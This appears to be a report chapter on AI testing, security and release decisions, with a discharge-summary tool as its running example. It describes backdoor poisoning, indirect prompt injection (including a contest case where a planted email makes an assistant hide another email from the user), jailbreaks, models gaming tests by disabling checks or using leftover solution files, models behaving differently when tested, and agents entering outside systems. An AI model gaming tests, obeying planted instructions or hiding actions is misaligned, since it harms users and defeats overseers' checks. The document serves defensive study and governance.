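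British government guidance suggests that organisations send doubtful cases to a person. Yorke simulated a rule that flags an output for review if the model's score for its most likely topic is below 0.99. In the main set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, so it picked out many of the errors. In a set-up that prompted the model to reason step by step, the same rule flagged 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the same as with no rule. Across the eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

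This is partly because Yorke's program read the score at one point in the model's output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. The result shows that a review rule can stop working after a change of prompt, but not that reasoning makes a model overconfident. An organisation that changed its prompt could go from checking a third of its outputs to checking almost none, and it could not detect this from its accuracy figure.

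Testers can raise a system's score without improving the system. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% without any change to the labels. With a pass mark of 75%, the system would have failed on the full set and passed on the reduced one. The exclusions were also uneven, removing half of the questions about public lands.

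How much these differences matter depends on what the reader needs from the results. The same five topics were the most common in every set-up, so any set-up would have given an adequate broad picture of parliament's interests. But the two largest topics swapped places in three set-ups, which would matter to someone writing that one of them came first.

The experiment covers one task and one model, so the percentages may be quite different for other tasks or newer models. Yorke originally ran 17 set-ups but lost the raw outputs, and had usable labels and scores for only eight. The five repeats took place about five months after the main experiment, and the model may have changed in between, which could account for some of the apparent effect of the set-ups. No human reviewers took part, so it is unknown how many of the flagged errors they would have corrected. The broader finding, that similar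 average scores can hide different results for individual cases, is better supported because earlier research found the same pattern in simpler classifiers.

### What official documents ask organisations to test

Yorke then examined 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they required checks that would reveal such problems. In both groups, organisations are expected to test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review its output when the stakes are high. However, organisations can choose many of the measures and pass marks themselves.

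The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them, which should make it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. The Act also requires consistent performance but does not specify how much repeated runs may differ. A guide by the UK's National Audit Office and five other audit institutions recommends running the same prompt several times but sets no limit on the variation either. Yorke found no passage on the effect of dropping disputed cases from a test.

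One British testing framework gives an illustrative pass mark under which reviewers must consider more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That may suit a tool for sorting correspondence, but for discharge letters it would allow almost 4,000 unacceptable summaries a day in the imagined health service. A hospital would be making a serious mistake if it copied the example.

The UK documents mostly expect public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU makes providers responsible for more of the testing. The comparison is uneven because it mixes binding law with voluntary guidance and leaves out guidance from individual EU countries. Yorke used AI tools to help classify the passages and checked every entry, but does not report that a second person classified them independently. The documents also can't show what organisations do in practice.

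### Other causes of the evaluation gap

A model's training data may include the test questions, because developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. Evaluators call this contamination. Keeping the questions private reduces it. In July 2026, NIST started a voluntary programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Its three initial tasks all involve analysing images, so it is of little help yet to someone buying a writing tool.

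Even when the questions stay secret, a test score can be hard to interpret if the developer trained the model on tasks that closely resemble the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a good score reflects good behaviour in general or training for such benchmarks.

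Models can also find shortcuts during the test itself, and testers who read only the final score will not notice. The International Network warns of models that search for the answers online, use solution files that testers left behind or disable the checks that would have failed them.

Many test tasks are unlike real use. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one, but a doctor who asks it for a summary gives it no answers to choose from. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that the size of the gap is hard to predict from one format alone.

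A benchmark may also miss a change that users would notice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to the original models' scores. A company that relied on those scores could have released the warmer version believing that only its tone had changed.

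Organisations often add tools, data or other models to an AI system after the developer has finished testing it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that testing a model on its own is a misleading guide to how safe it will be as part of an agent. Even without new tools, cloud companies may run the same model with different settings, some of which make it less capable, so a hospital, for example, may not be using exactly what the developer tested.

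Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most important behaviours of AI systems appear only after release, as the data shift and users adapt to what the system does. For example, doctors who found few errors in a tool's first hundred letters may read the next thousand less carefully. More errors could then reach patients even if the tool's error rate stayed the same.

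Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so good behaviour in testing may not carry over to real use.

### What better testing could fix

Many of these weaknesses have practical remedies. Testers can write new questions and keep them private, use several formats and test the complete system with its tools. The hospital can test the exact prompt its doctors will use, repeat the runs and test again after each update. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own needs, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. All this takes money and expert time, which a small hospital may not have.

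Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found that only one result gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. None gave the correlation between similar tests. Developers already have most of these figures, so reporting them would take little extra work. NIST has published statistical methods for stating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and demonstrated them on 22 language models.

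Testers can find more rare failures by concentrating on cases where those failures are likely. A thousand letters about ambiguous heart scans will reveal more confusion between "moderate" and "severe" than a thousand random letters would, although they won't show how often it happens overall. Testers also need to know whether their method works. The hospital could plant 100 known errors in a batch of letters and count how many the graders find. Similarly, a developer can try its test on a model it knows to be dangerous.

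Kaur uses an example to show how much the value of a clean test result depends on the method's false alarm rate. Suppose an unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 ordinary test prompts and an acceptable model fails half as often. If a testing method exposes a problem in 90% of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean result from it is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts. If the method raises a false alarm for 85% of acceptable models, a clean result tells us very little. These numbers are illustrative, and developers rarely publish the real ones.

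Mathematical proof can replace part of the testing for some software. If engineers prove that a program is correct for 99.9% of its inputs, they need to sample test inputs only from the remaining 0.1%. Testing for a target of one failure in a billion runs then takes roughly three million runs instead of three billion. Nobody can yet prove that a language model will write accurate letters, but a hospital could add a simple program that compares each diagnosis in the letter with the coded diagnosis in the record, and engineers could prove that program correct.

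Testing has other limits that more money would not remove. No finite number of passed tests can show that a system will never fail. A test on today's patients and uses supports a claim about next year's only if they are similar enough, and nobody can sample next year's patients now. Tests also cannot determine how many dangerous errors a day are acceptable.

Real use eventually produces the cases that testing missed. At 20,000 summaries a day, the imagined health service would write its first three million in five months. Someone would have to check those summaries to find a one-in-a-million error, and by then they would already have gone to patients and their doctors.

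## What makes an AI system secure and how that is checked

The rule of three treats failures as chance events, so a hospital might reasonably accept a tool that garbles one letter in 100,000. But an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail, and can then use it repeatedly.

Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection against accidents, and security is protection against someone who wants the system to fail. It is an accident if a discharge tool writes "severe" for "moderate" because a note was ambiguous, and an attack if someone plants text in the notes to make the tool leave out an allergy. Both may harm the patient equally, but a larger random sample of test letters would help reveal the accident and do almost nothing to reveal the attack. Stanford HAI defines robustness as withstanding both natural and adversarial events, so a buyer who reads that a product is "robust" should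 ask which kind the supplier tested.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually break security down into three properties, which also underlie the "secure and resilient" characteristic in NIST's framework.

| Property | What it means for an AI system | How an attacker could break it in a discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can see the data, the prompt and the trained model | Trick the tool into revealing another patient's notes |
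| Integrity | Only authorised people can change the data, the model and its instructions | Plant text that makes the tool omit an allergy |
| Availability | The system works when its users need it | Send requests that use up its computing capacity |

Integrity is especially hard to check in AI systems. An engineer who suspects that someone has altered an ordinary program can compare it with a trusted copy, but no such copy exists for a model whose training data were corrupt from the start.

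### Kinds of attack

Attackers can poison a model by adding malicious material to its training data, either to make the model worse in general or to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Securing Intelligence*, Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites research by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor. The number did not grow with the size of the model or its training data, so a developer cannot rely on a large training set for protection. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because their questions will not contain the trigger.

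A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or send the model many queries and use the answers to imitate it. A related attack, model inversion, uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about its training data. Whoever holds stolen weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the stolen copy back, as with a model that anyone can download.

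Attackers can also tamper with a component that someone else supplies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a guide by Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical organisation that uses an AI agent to approve purchases and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In a real breach in August 2025, according to Nguyen, attackers obtained security tokens from Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat product connected to its customers' Salesforce systems, and compromised data at more than 700 companies.

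The fourth kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, needs no access to the model or its suppliers. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and the assistant obeys them, even if the user asked only for a summary. Researchers used this attack on the Comet browser.

### Why hostile text has no complete fix

Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into web forms, which the database then ran. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of an email reach it as one sequence of text, and the model has to infer from wording and context which parts to follow.

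Developers can mark outside text as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions inside it. Attacks then fail more often, but the model has only learned a tendency to ignore such instructions, and unusual wording can still get past it. A filter that screens the text first has the same problem if it is also a trained model. Researchers have tailored attacks to specific defences and broken some whose reported attack success rate had been zero. OpenAI red-teamed its ChatGPT Atlas browser extensively before launching it in October 2025 but still acknowledged, as Nguyen notes, that prompt injection was unsolved.

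The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

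An organisation can still limit what a successful attack achieves. Planted text could corrupt a draft from Groningen's discharge tool, but a doctor reviews the draft before it is used. An agent that could also send letters and change prescriptions would let an attacker do much more harm. Restricting an agent's permissions is therefore the most dependable protection, but it also makes the agent less useful.

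### Results under deliberate attack

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the models tested earned "good" or "very good" in ordinary use. A separate test used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's summary, scores fell for all the models, but according to the chapter itself, "nearly every" system scored lower, some by a full grade or more. The jailbreak test was a trial version and identified the models only by number, so it supports the general point that jailbreaks weaken safeguards but cannot help anyone choose a product.

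The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, but the greater worry for agents is an outsider who attacks the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that measured this vulnerability. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated web pages. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a single marketing email. The attacker has to make the assistant mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign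 of it.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the 13 models resisted every attack. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

When the researchers reran the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests a general weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. Resistance to attack had no statistically significant link with scores on GPQA, a hard science benchmark, so the capability results that developers readily publish are a poor guide to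 security.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They did not test attackers who adapt over several messages, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Newer models may do better. Of the attacks that the researchers had collected, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, though the contest hid the models' names from participants.

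Even a rate of 0.5% offers limited comfort, because an attacker can keep trying. The arithmetic behind the rule of three also gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a success rate of *p*:

| Attempts | Chance of a success at 0.5% per attempt | Chance of a success at 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | More than 99.9% |
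| 1,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and because no participant succeeded in some scenarios on the strongest model. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports an earlier and larger contest, also found that repeated attempts make success more likely. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times (3.4%). The organisers then replayed a selection of strong attacks. With one attempt per target, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the targets. With ten attempts, most models broke them for nearly all targets.

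Attackers can now also automate their work. On 30 November 2026 CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, issued an alert about AI agents built for hacking. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports the agency's assessment that these tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but at greater speed and scale. The alert covers intrusions into computer systems in general, but if the same automation makes prompt injection easier, defenders should plan for the lower rows of the table.

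A security test result therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attackers made and what they knew. Companies can get some outside help with testing. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does hands-on red-teaming of American agent products, but only on a voluntary basis.

### How many organisations check

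The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with the consultancy Accenture, reports that 64% of organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% review their tools periodically, 24% assess them only once, and about a third have no process for this.

The World Economic Forum asked only whether the organisation had "a process in place". A respondent could truthfully answer yes even if the process was a short form that staff often skipped and nobody had tried to attack the tool. The Forum's description of these organisations as "assessing" their tools therefore claims more than the answers show. The respondents were also not a random sample. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes them as 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector cyber security leaders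 in 92 countries. They probably pay more attention to security than most.

A rise of 27 points is still large enough to suggest that more organisations have adopted some formal check. The 24% that check once can miss new attacks that appear afterwards, even if the tool never changes. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years".

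### What the ETSI standard asks for

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* gives organisations a more detailed idea of what a check should include. The European standards body adopted it in December 2025. It builds partly on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It defines "developers" as those who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", roughly the deployers, as those who put it to use.

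| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Cover AI-specific attacks such as poisoned data, and review the analysis regularly |
| Testing | Developers test whatever they release; operators test before deployment | Use independent security testers; developers share their findings with operators |
| Outside components | Assess their risks, and justify in writing the use of any that are poorly documented or secured | – |
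| Public training data | Developers document where the data came from and how they obtained it | Record at least the source and the date |
| Permissions | Give the system only the access it needs | – |
| Updates | Developers provide security updates where possible | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

Under this standard, the Groningen hospital would have to test the discharge tool before using it, with Epic's support. Epic would have to rerun evaluations of GPT-4o before building on the model. But the standard only recommends that Epic share its own test findings with the hospital. That seems a mistake, because the hospital cannot see the full prompt and has few other ways to learn where the tool is weak.

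Developers must also tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, such as prompt injection, and operators must pass the warning on to users. However, the standard sets no pass mark for any of the tests, and operators may weigh the cost of a safeguard against their own tolerance for risk. ETSI concedes that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with safeguards.

### What security agencies advise about agents

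The guide by Australia's cyber security centre and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain is much stricter about agents. It tells organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), updated in September, keeps that advice. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies also want regular red-teaming, checks on components from other suppliers, and human approval of actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records.

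Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent that reads a company's email or a hospital's patient records, since both are sensitive. But companies sell agents for this kind of work, and in a 2025 survey cited by Dziemian and colleagues, 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. The agencies' caution is reasonable given the contest results, but many organisations will probably ignore it unless they get more practical advice on which sensitive tasks are acceptable and with what safeguards.

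Agents can also cause damage without an attacker, as when AI models entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents with "rogue" agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary.

### Which of these duties bind anyone

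Neither the ETSI standard nor the agencies' guidance is law. "Shall" in the standard marks what an organisation must do to claim compliance, and no organisation has to make that claim. National standards bodies, but not companies, had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, which suggests that following the standard does not entitle a company to presume that it complies with the AI Act.

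The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" cybersecurity will bind providers of high-risk systems once it takes effect, and ETSI reminds organisations that data protection law may already apply to them. A buyer can also make the standard binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital could use such a contract to require a supplier like Epic to share test findings, which the standard only recommends, but it would need enough bargaining power to make the supplier agree.

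## How a decision to release is made and justified

A hospital that persuades its supplier to share every test result must still decide whether to use the AI tool, just as a developer must decide whether to release a new model. Someone must choose how much risk is acceptable, and someone must have the authority to refuse. Organisations can use several instruments to make this decision from the evidence, but in most of them the organisation that wants to go ahead is also the one that decides.

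| Instrument | What goes in | Who decides | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and planned safeguards | The company's leadership | A model reaches a capability threshold and the safeguards are not ready |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, for one use in one setting | Whoever must accept the risk, such as a hospital's board | A doubt that the evidence cannot answer |
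| Conformity assessment (EU) | Technical documents, test results and quality controls | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products | The system fails a legal requirement |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | The intended use, the people affected and the risks to them | The deployer | The deployer's own judgement; the regulator receives the result but does not have to approve it |
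| Minimum practices under memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Tests, an impact assessment, and plans for oversight and appeals | The federal agency | A missing practice, unless the agency waives it |

### Developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for the most severe risks of its models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. The developer can therefore release a model quickly unless it has the capability, in which case the safeguards must be in place first.

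OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The framework also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical", even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership may reject that advice, so the decision depends largely on what a few executives consider "sufficient", although a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

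OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to check first that the overall risk would not rise much. This clause is defensible because holding a model back achieves little if people can already get the same capability elsewhere. But Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have also written frameworks that measure risk partly against what competitors offer. If every company does this, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

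### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the 12 companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at the summit but not published one. The paper scores each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups.

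| Group of criteria | Median score | Best company | Score for copying the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The lowest overall score was Cohere's 8%. The standard is demanding, and the researchers accept that a young industry will do less well than one with decades of practice. The shortfall shown in the last column is harder to excuse, because that column counts only promises that some AI company has already made. A company that adopted all of them would score three times the median.

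Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead, but none reached 25% for defining the risk they will accept in terms an outsider could check. Many frameworks are fairly clear about who decides but vague about what would lead the company to refuse. Most use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. The median score for safeguards against a loss of human control was 6%, because companies tend to describe research they hope to do. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, which is a serious omission when the technology is unprecedented.

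Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Grok 4's results may not have caused the change, but xAI gave outsiders no explanation that would rule this out. Google DeepMind's third version replaced the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function". Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development on its own if necessary. It published its reasons at length, so critics could at least dispute them. The grades do not take that change into account.

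Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that writes little. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A gap of a few points between companies therefore means little. The researchers' finding that the companies' promises are vague is much more reliable, because they published a quotation and a reason for each score, which anyone can check.

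### Duties to publish a framework

California's SB 53 turned this voluntary practice into a duty for large developers in January 2026. They must publish and follow a framework that covers both internal use and release of their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma: the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. Legislators can later write stricter rules with better information.

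A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A company can most easily avoid fines by committing to very little. SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing subjects a framework must cover and requiring companies to justify material changes publicly. If the duty to justify changes had existed in August 2025, xAI would have had to explain its missing thresholds.

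From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois has followed the same model. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". They can show compliance by signing a code of practice that commits them to supplying a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Compared with California, the EU relies more on officials and less on outside readers to notice a weak framework.

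In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept its older framework for its own approach, which in places goes beyond the law. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. This is legitimate, but it could make a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex harder to resolve, since the parties would first have to agree on which document OpenAI had to follow.

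### A safety case for the discharge tool

Frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they don't help a hospital worried that a discharge summary will omit an allergy. A safety case can deal with both kinds of risk. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that developers of frontier models tend to use: the model is unable to cause the harm, other controls would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. A discharge tool can write "severe" for "moderate" by mistake, so the hospital can't rely on the first or third argument. Its case has to rest on controls, mainly the doctor who reads the draft.

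Suppose a hospital like Groningen's claims that, with a doctor reviewing every draft, at most one letter in 1,000 will reach the family doctor with an error that could lead to the wrong treatment. It might choose that limit because letters written by its doctors contain such errors about as often. The numbers below are invented, but a real case would have the same structure.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
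|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error | Clinicians check 1,000 drafts against the full records and find four such errors | The test left out patients with the most complicated histories |
| Doctors catch at least 90% of those errors | Researchers plant 200 errors in drafts, and doctors correct 188 | The doctors knew about the trial and read more carefully than they will in a year |
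| Planted text cannot change a letter without anyone noticing | Testers try to hide instructions in the notes; the tool can write drafts but cannot send them | A new attack makes the tool leave out an allergy, and the draft still looks normal |
| The hospital is using the version it tested | A contract obliges Epic to announce changes to the model or prompt, and the hospital then retests | Someone in the supply chain changes the model without notice |
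| The hospital would notice a rise in errors and could stop | Staff check random letters every month, and doctors can still write letters by hand | Family doctors who find errors have nobody to tell |

The limit of one letter in 1,000 comes from the first two sub-claims. Four errors in 1,000 drafts give a 95% upper bound of about 0.9% on the error rate, and 12 missed errors out of 200 give one of just under 10% on the miss rate. Multiplying the sub-claims' limits of 1% and 10% gives 0.1%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be about 90% confident that both hold.

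The multiplication also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. That may well be false, because a doctor can see a wrong dose on the page but has to remember the record to notice an omission. If doctors catch only 70% of the real errors, up to three letters in 1,000 could be dangerous, and the claim fails even though the tool passed every test.

Some doubts weaken the argument more than others. If the test left out complicated patients, the hospital can test the tool on them or narrow the claim to exclude them. An unannounced change of model is worse, since it undermines the evidence for the first three rows at once. Writing the argument down shows which doubts are most serious before anyone signs it, which a folder of test reports would not.

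The NHS already requires clinical safety cases from both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it. A known weakness of the method is that the person writing the safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A hospital could guard against this by asking someone outside the project to challenge the case, with enough time and authority to ensure that objections are acted on.

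### Legal gates

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. For most of these uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality controls and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

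Yorke classes rules of this kind as management-based regulation, in which the law requires an organisation to control its risks but lets it decide how. The organisation knows its own system best, so delegating to it is not in itself a failure. But the regulator needs enough skill and staff to challenge the organisation's choices, because otherwise a self-assessment provides little more assurance than the organisation's word.

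The discharge tool would probably not reach this gate, because the Groningen researchers do not class it as a medical device and letter-writing is not on the Act's list. A sepsis alarm probably would, because it is a medical device that affects treatment. The distinction depends on each product's stated purpose, although a bad letter can also lead to the wrong treatment.

Some deployers must carry out a second check, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if things go wrong. They must then notify the regulator but do not have to wait for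 its permission, so the assessment stops a bad project only if the organisation acts on its own findings or a regulator reads them and intervenes.

Neither gate is in operation yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The technical standards that providers need were late, which is a fair reason for delay, since providers would otherwise have had to meet undefined requirements. But the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, and it sets a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. The postponement therefore gives companies about 16 more months to release products that may never have to pass the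 assessment.

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including tests before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that still fell short in April 2026.

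The agency also decides whether a system is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing, for example because it would seriously impede important work. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much the deadline changed. An agency could meet it by completing the required practices, granting a waiver, deciding that the system was not high-impact or switching it off. Only completing the practices or switching the system off makes anyone safer. Auditors reported in 2026 that the Internal Revenue Service had not assessed the risks of some of its AI, which gives some reason to doubt the deadline's effect. If any of those uses were high-impact, the tax agency had to assess them, waive the requirement or stop using them under the memorandum.

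None of these rules requires the developer of a general-purpose model to wait for a government's approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a requirement in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft, which an aviation authority can ground. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism. Under this plan, unlike under OpenAI's framework or the EU's self-assessment, someone with nothing to gain from a release could refuse it.

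### When waiting pays

Any gate costs time, and people who could have used the system lose its benefits in the meantime. A simple rule sets the two sides against each other. Waiting pays if

p × d × H > B × T

where p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, d the chance that an assessment would find it, H the harm avoided by finding it before release, B the benefit lost per day and T the number of days. Suppose the discharge tool saves a hospital €4,000 worth of doctors' time a day, the chance of a serious flaw is 10%, and the flaw would cause €5 million of harm. A longer assessment finds more, but with diminishing returns:

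| Wait | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 30% | €150,000 | €56,000 | €94,000 |
| 60 days | 60% | €300,000 | €240,000 | €60,000 |
| 90 days | 65% | €325,000 | €360,000 | −€35,000 |

A 60-day wait is better than no wait, but a 14-day wait is better still, because the first two weeks of checks are the most productive. Comparing a delay only with no delay can therefore justify one that is too long. The result also depends on guesses, such as the chance of a flaw. If that chance is 5%, only the 14-day wait is still better than no wait.

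The rule assumes that staff spend the wait testing, that they would fix or drop a flawed tool, and that injuries and saved hours can both be measured in money. It also assumes that nobody uses something worse in the meantime. If doctors paste patients' notes into a public chatbot while they wait, the delay avoids less harm than the rule implies. The rule also compares waiting only with a full release and leaves out the option of a small pilot.

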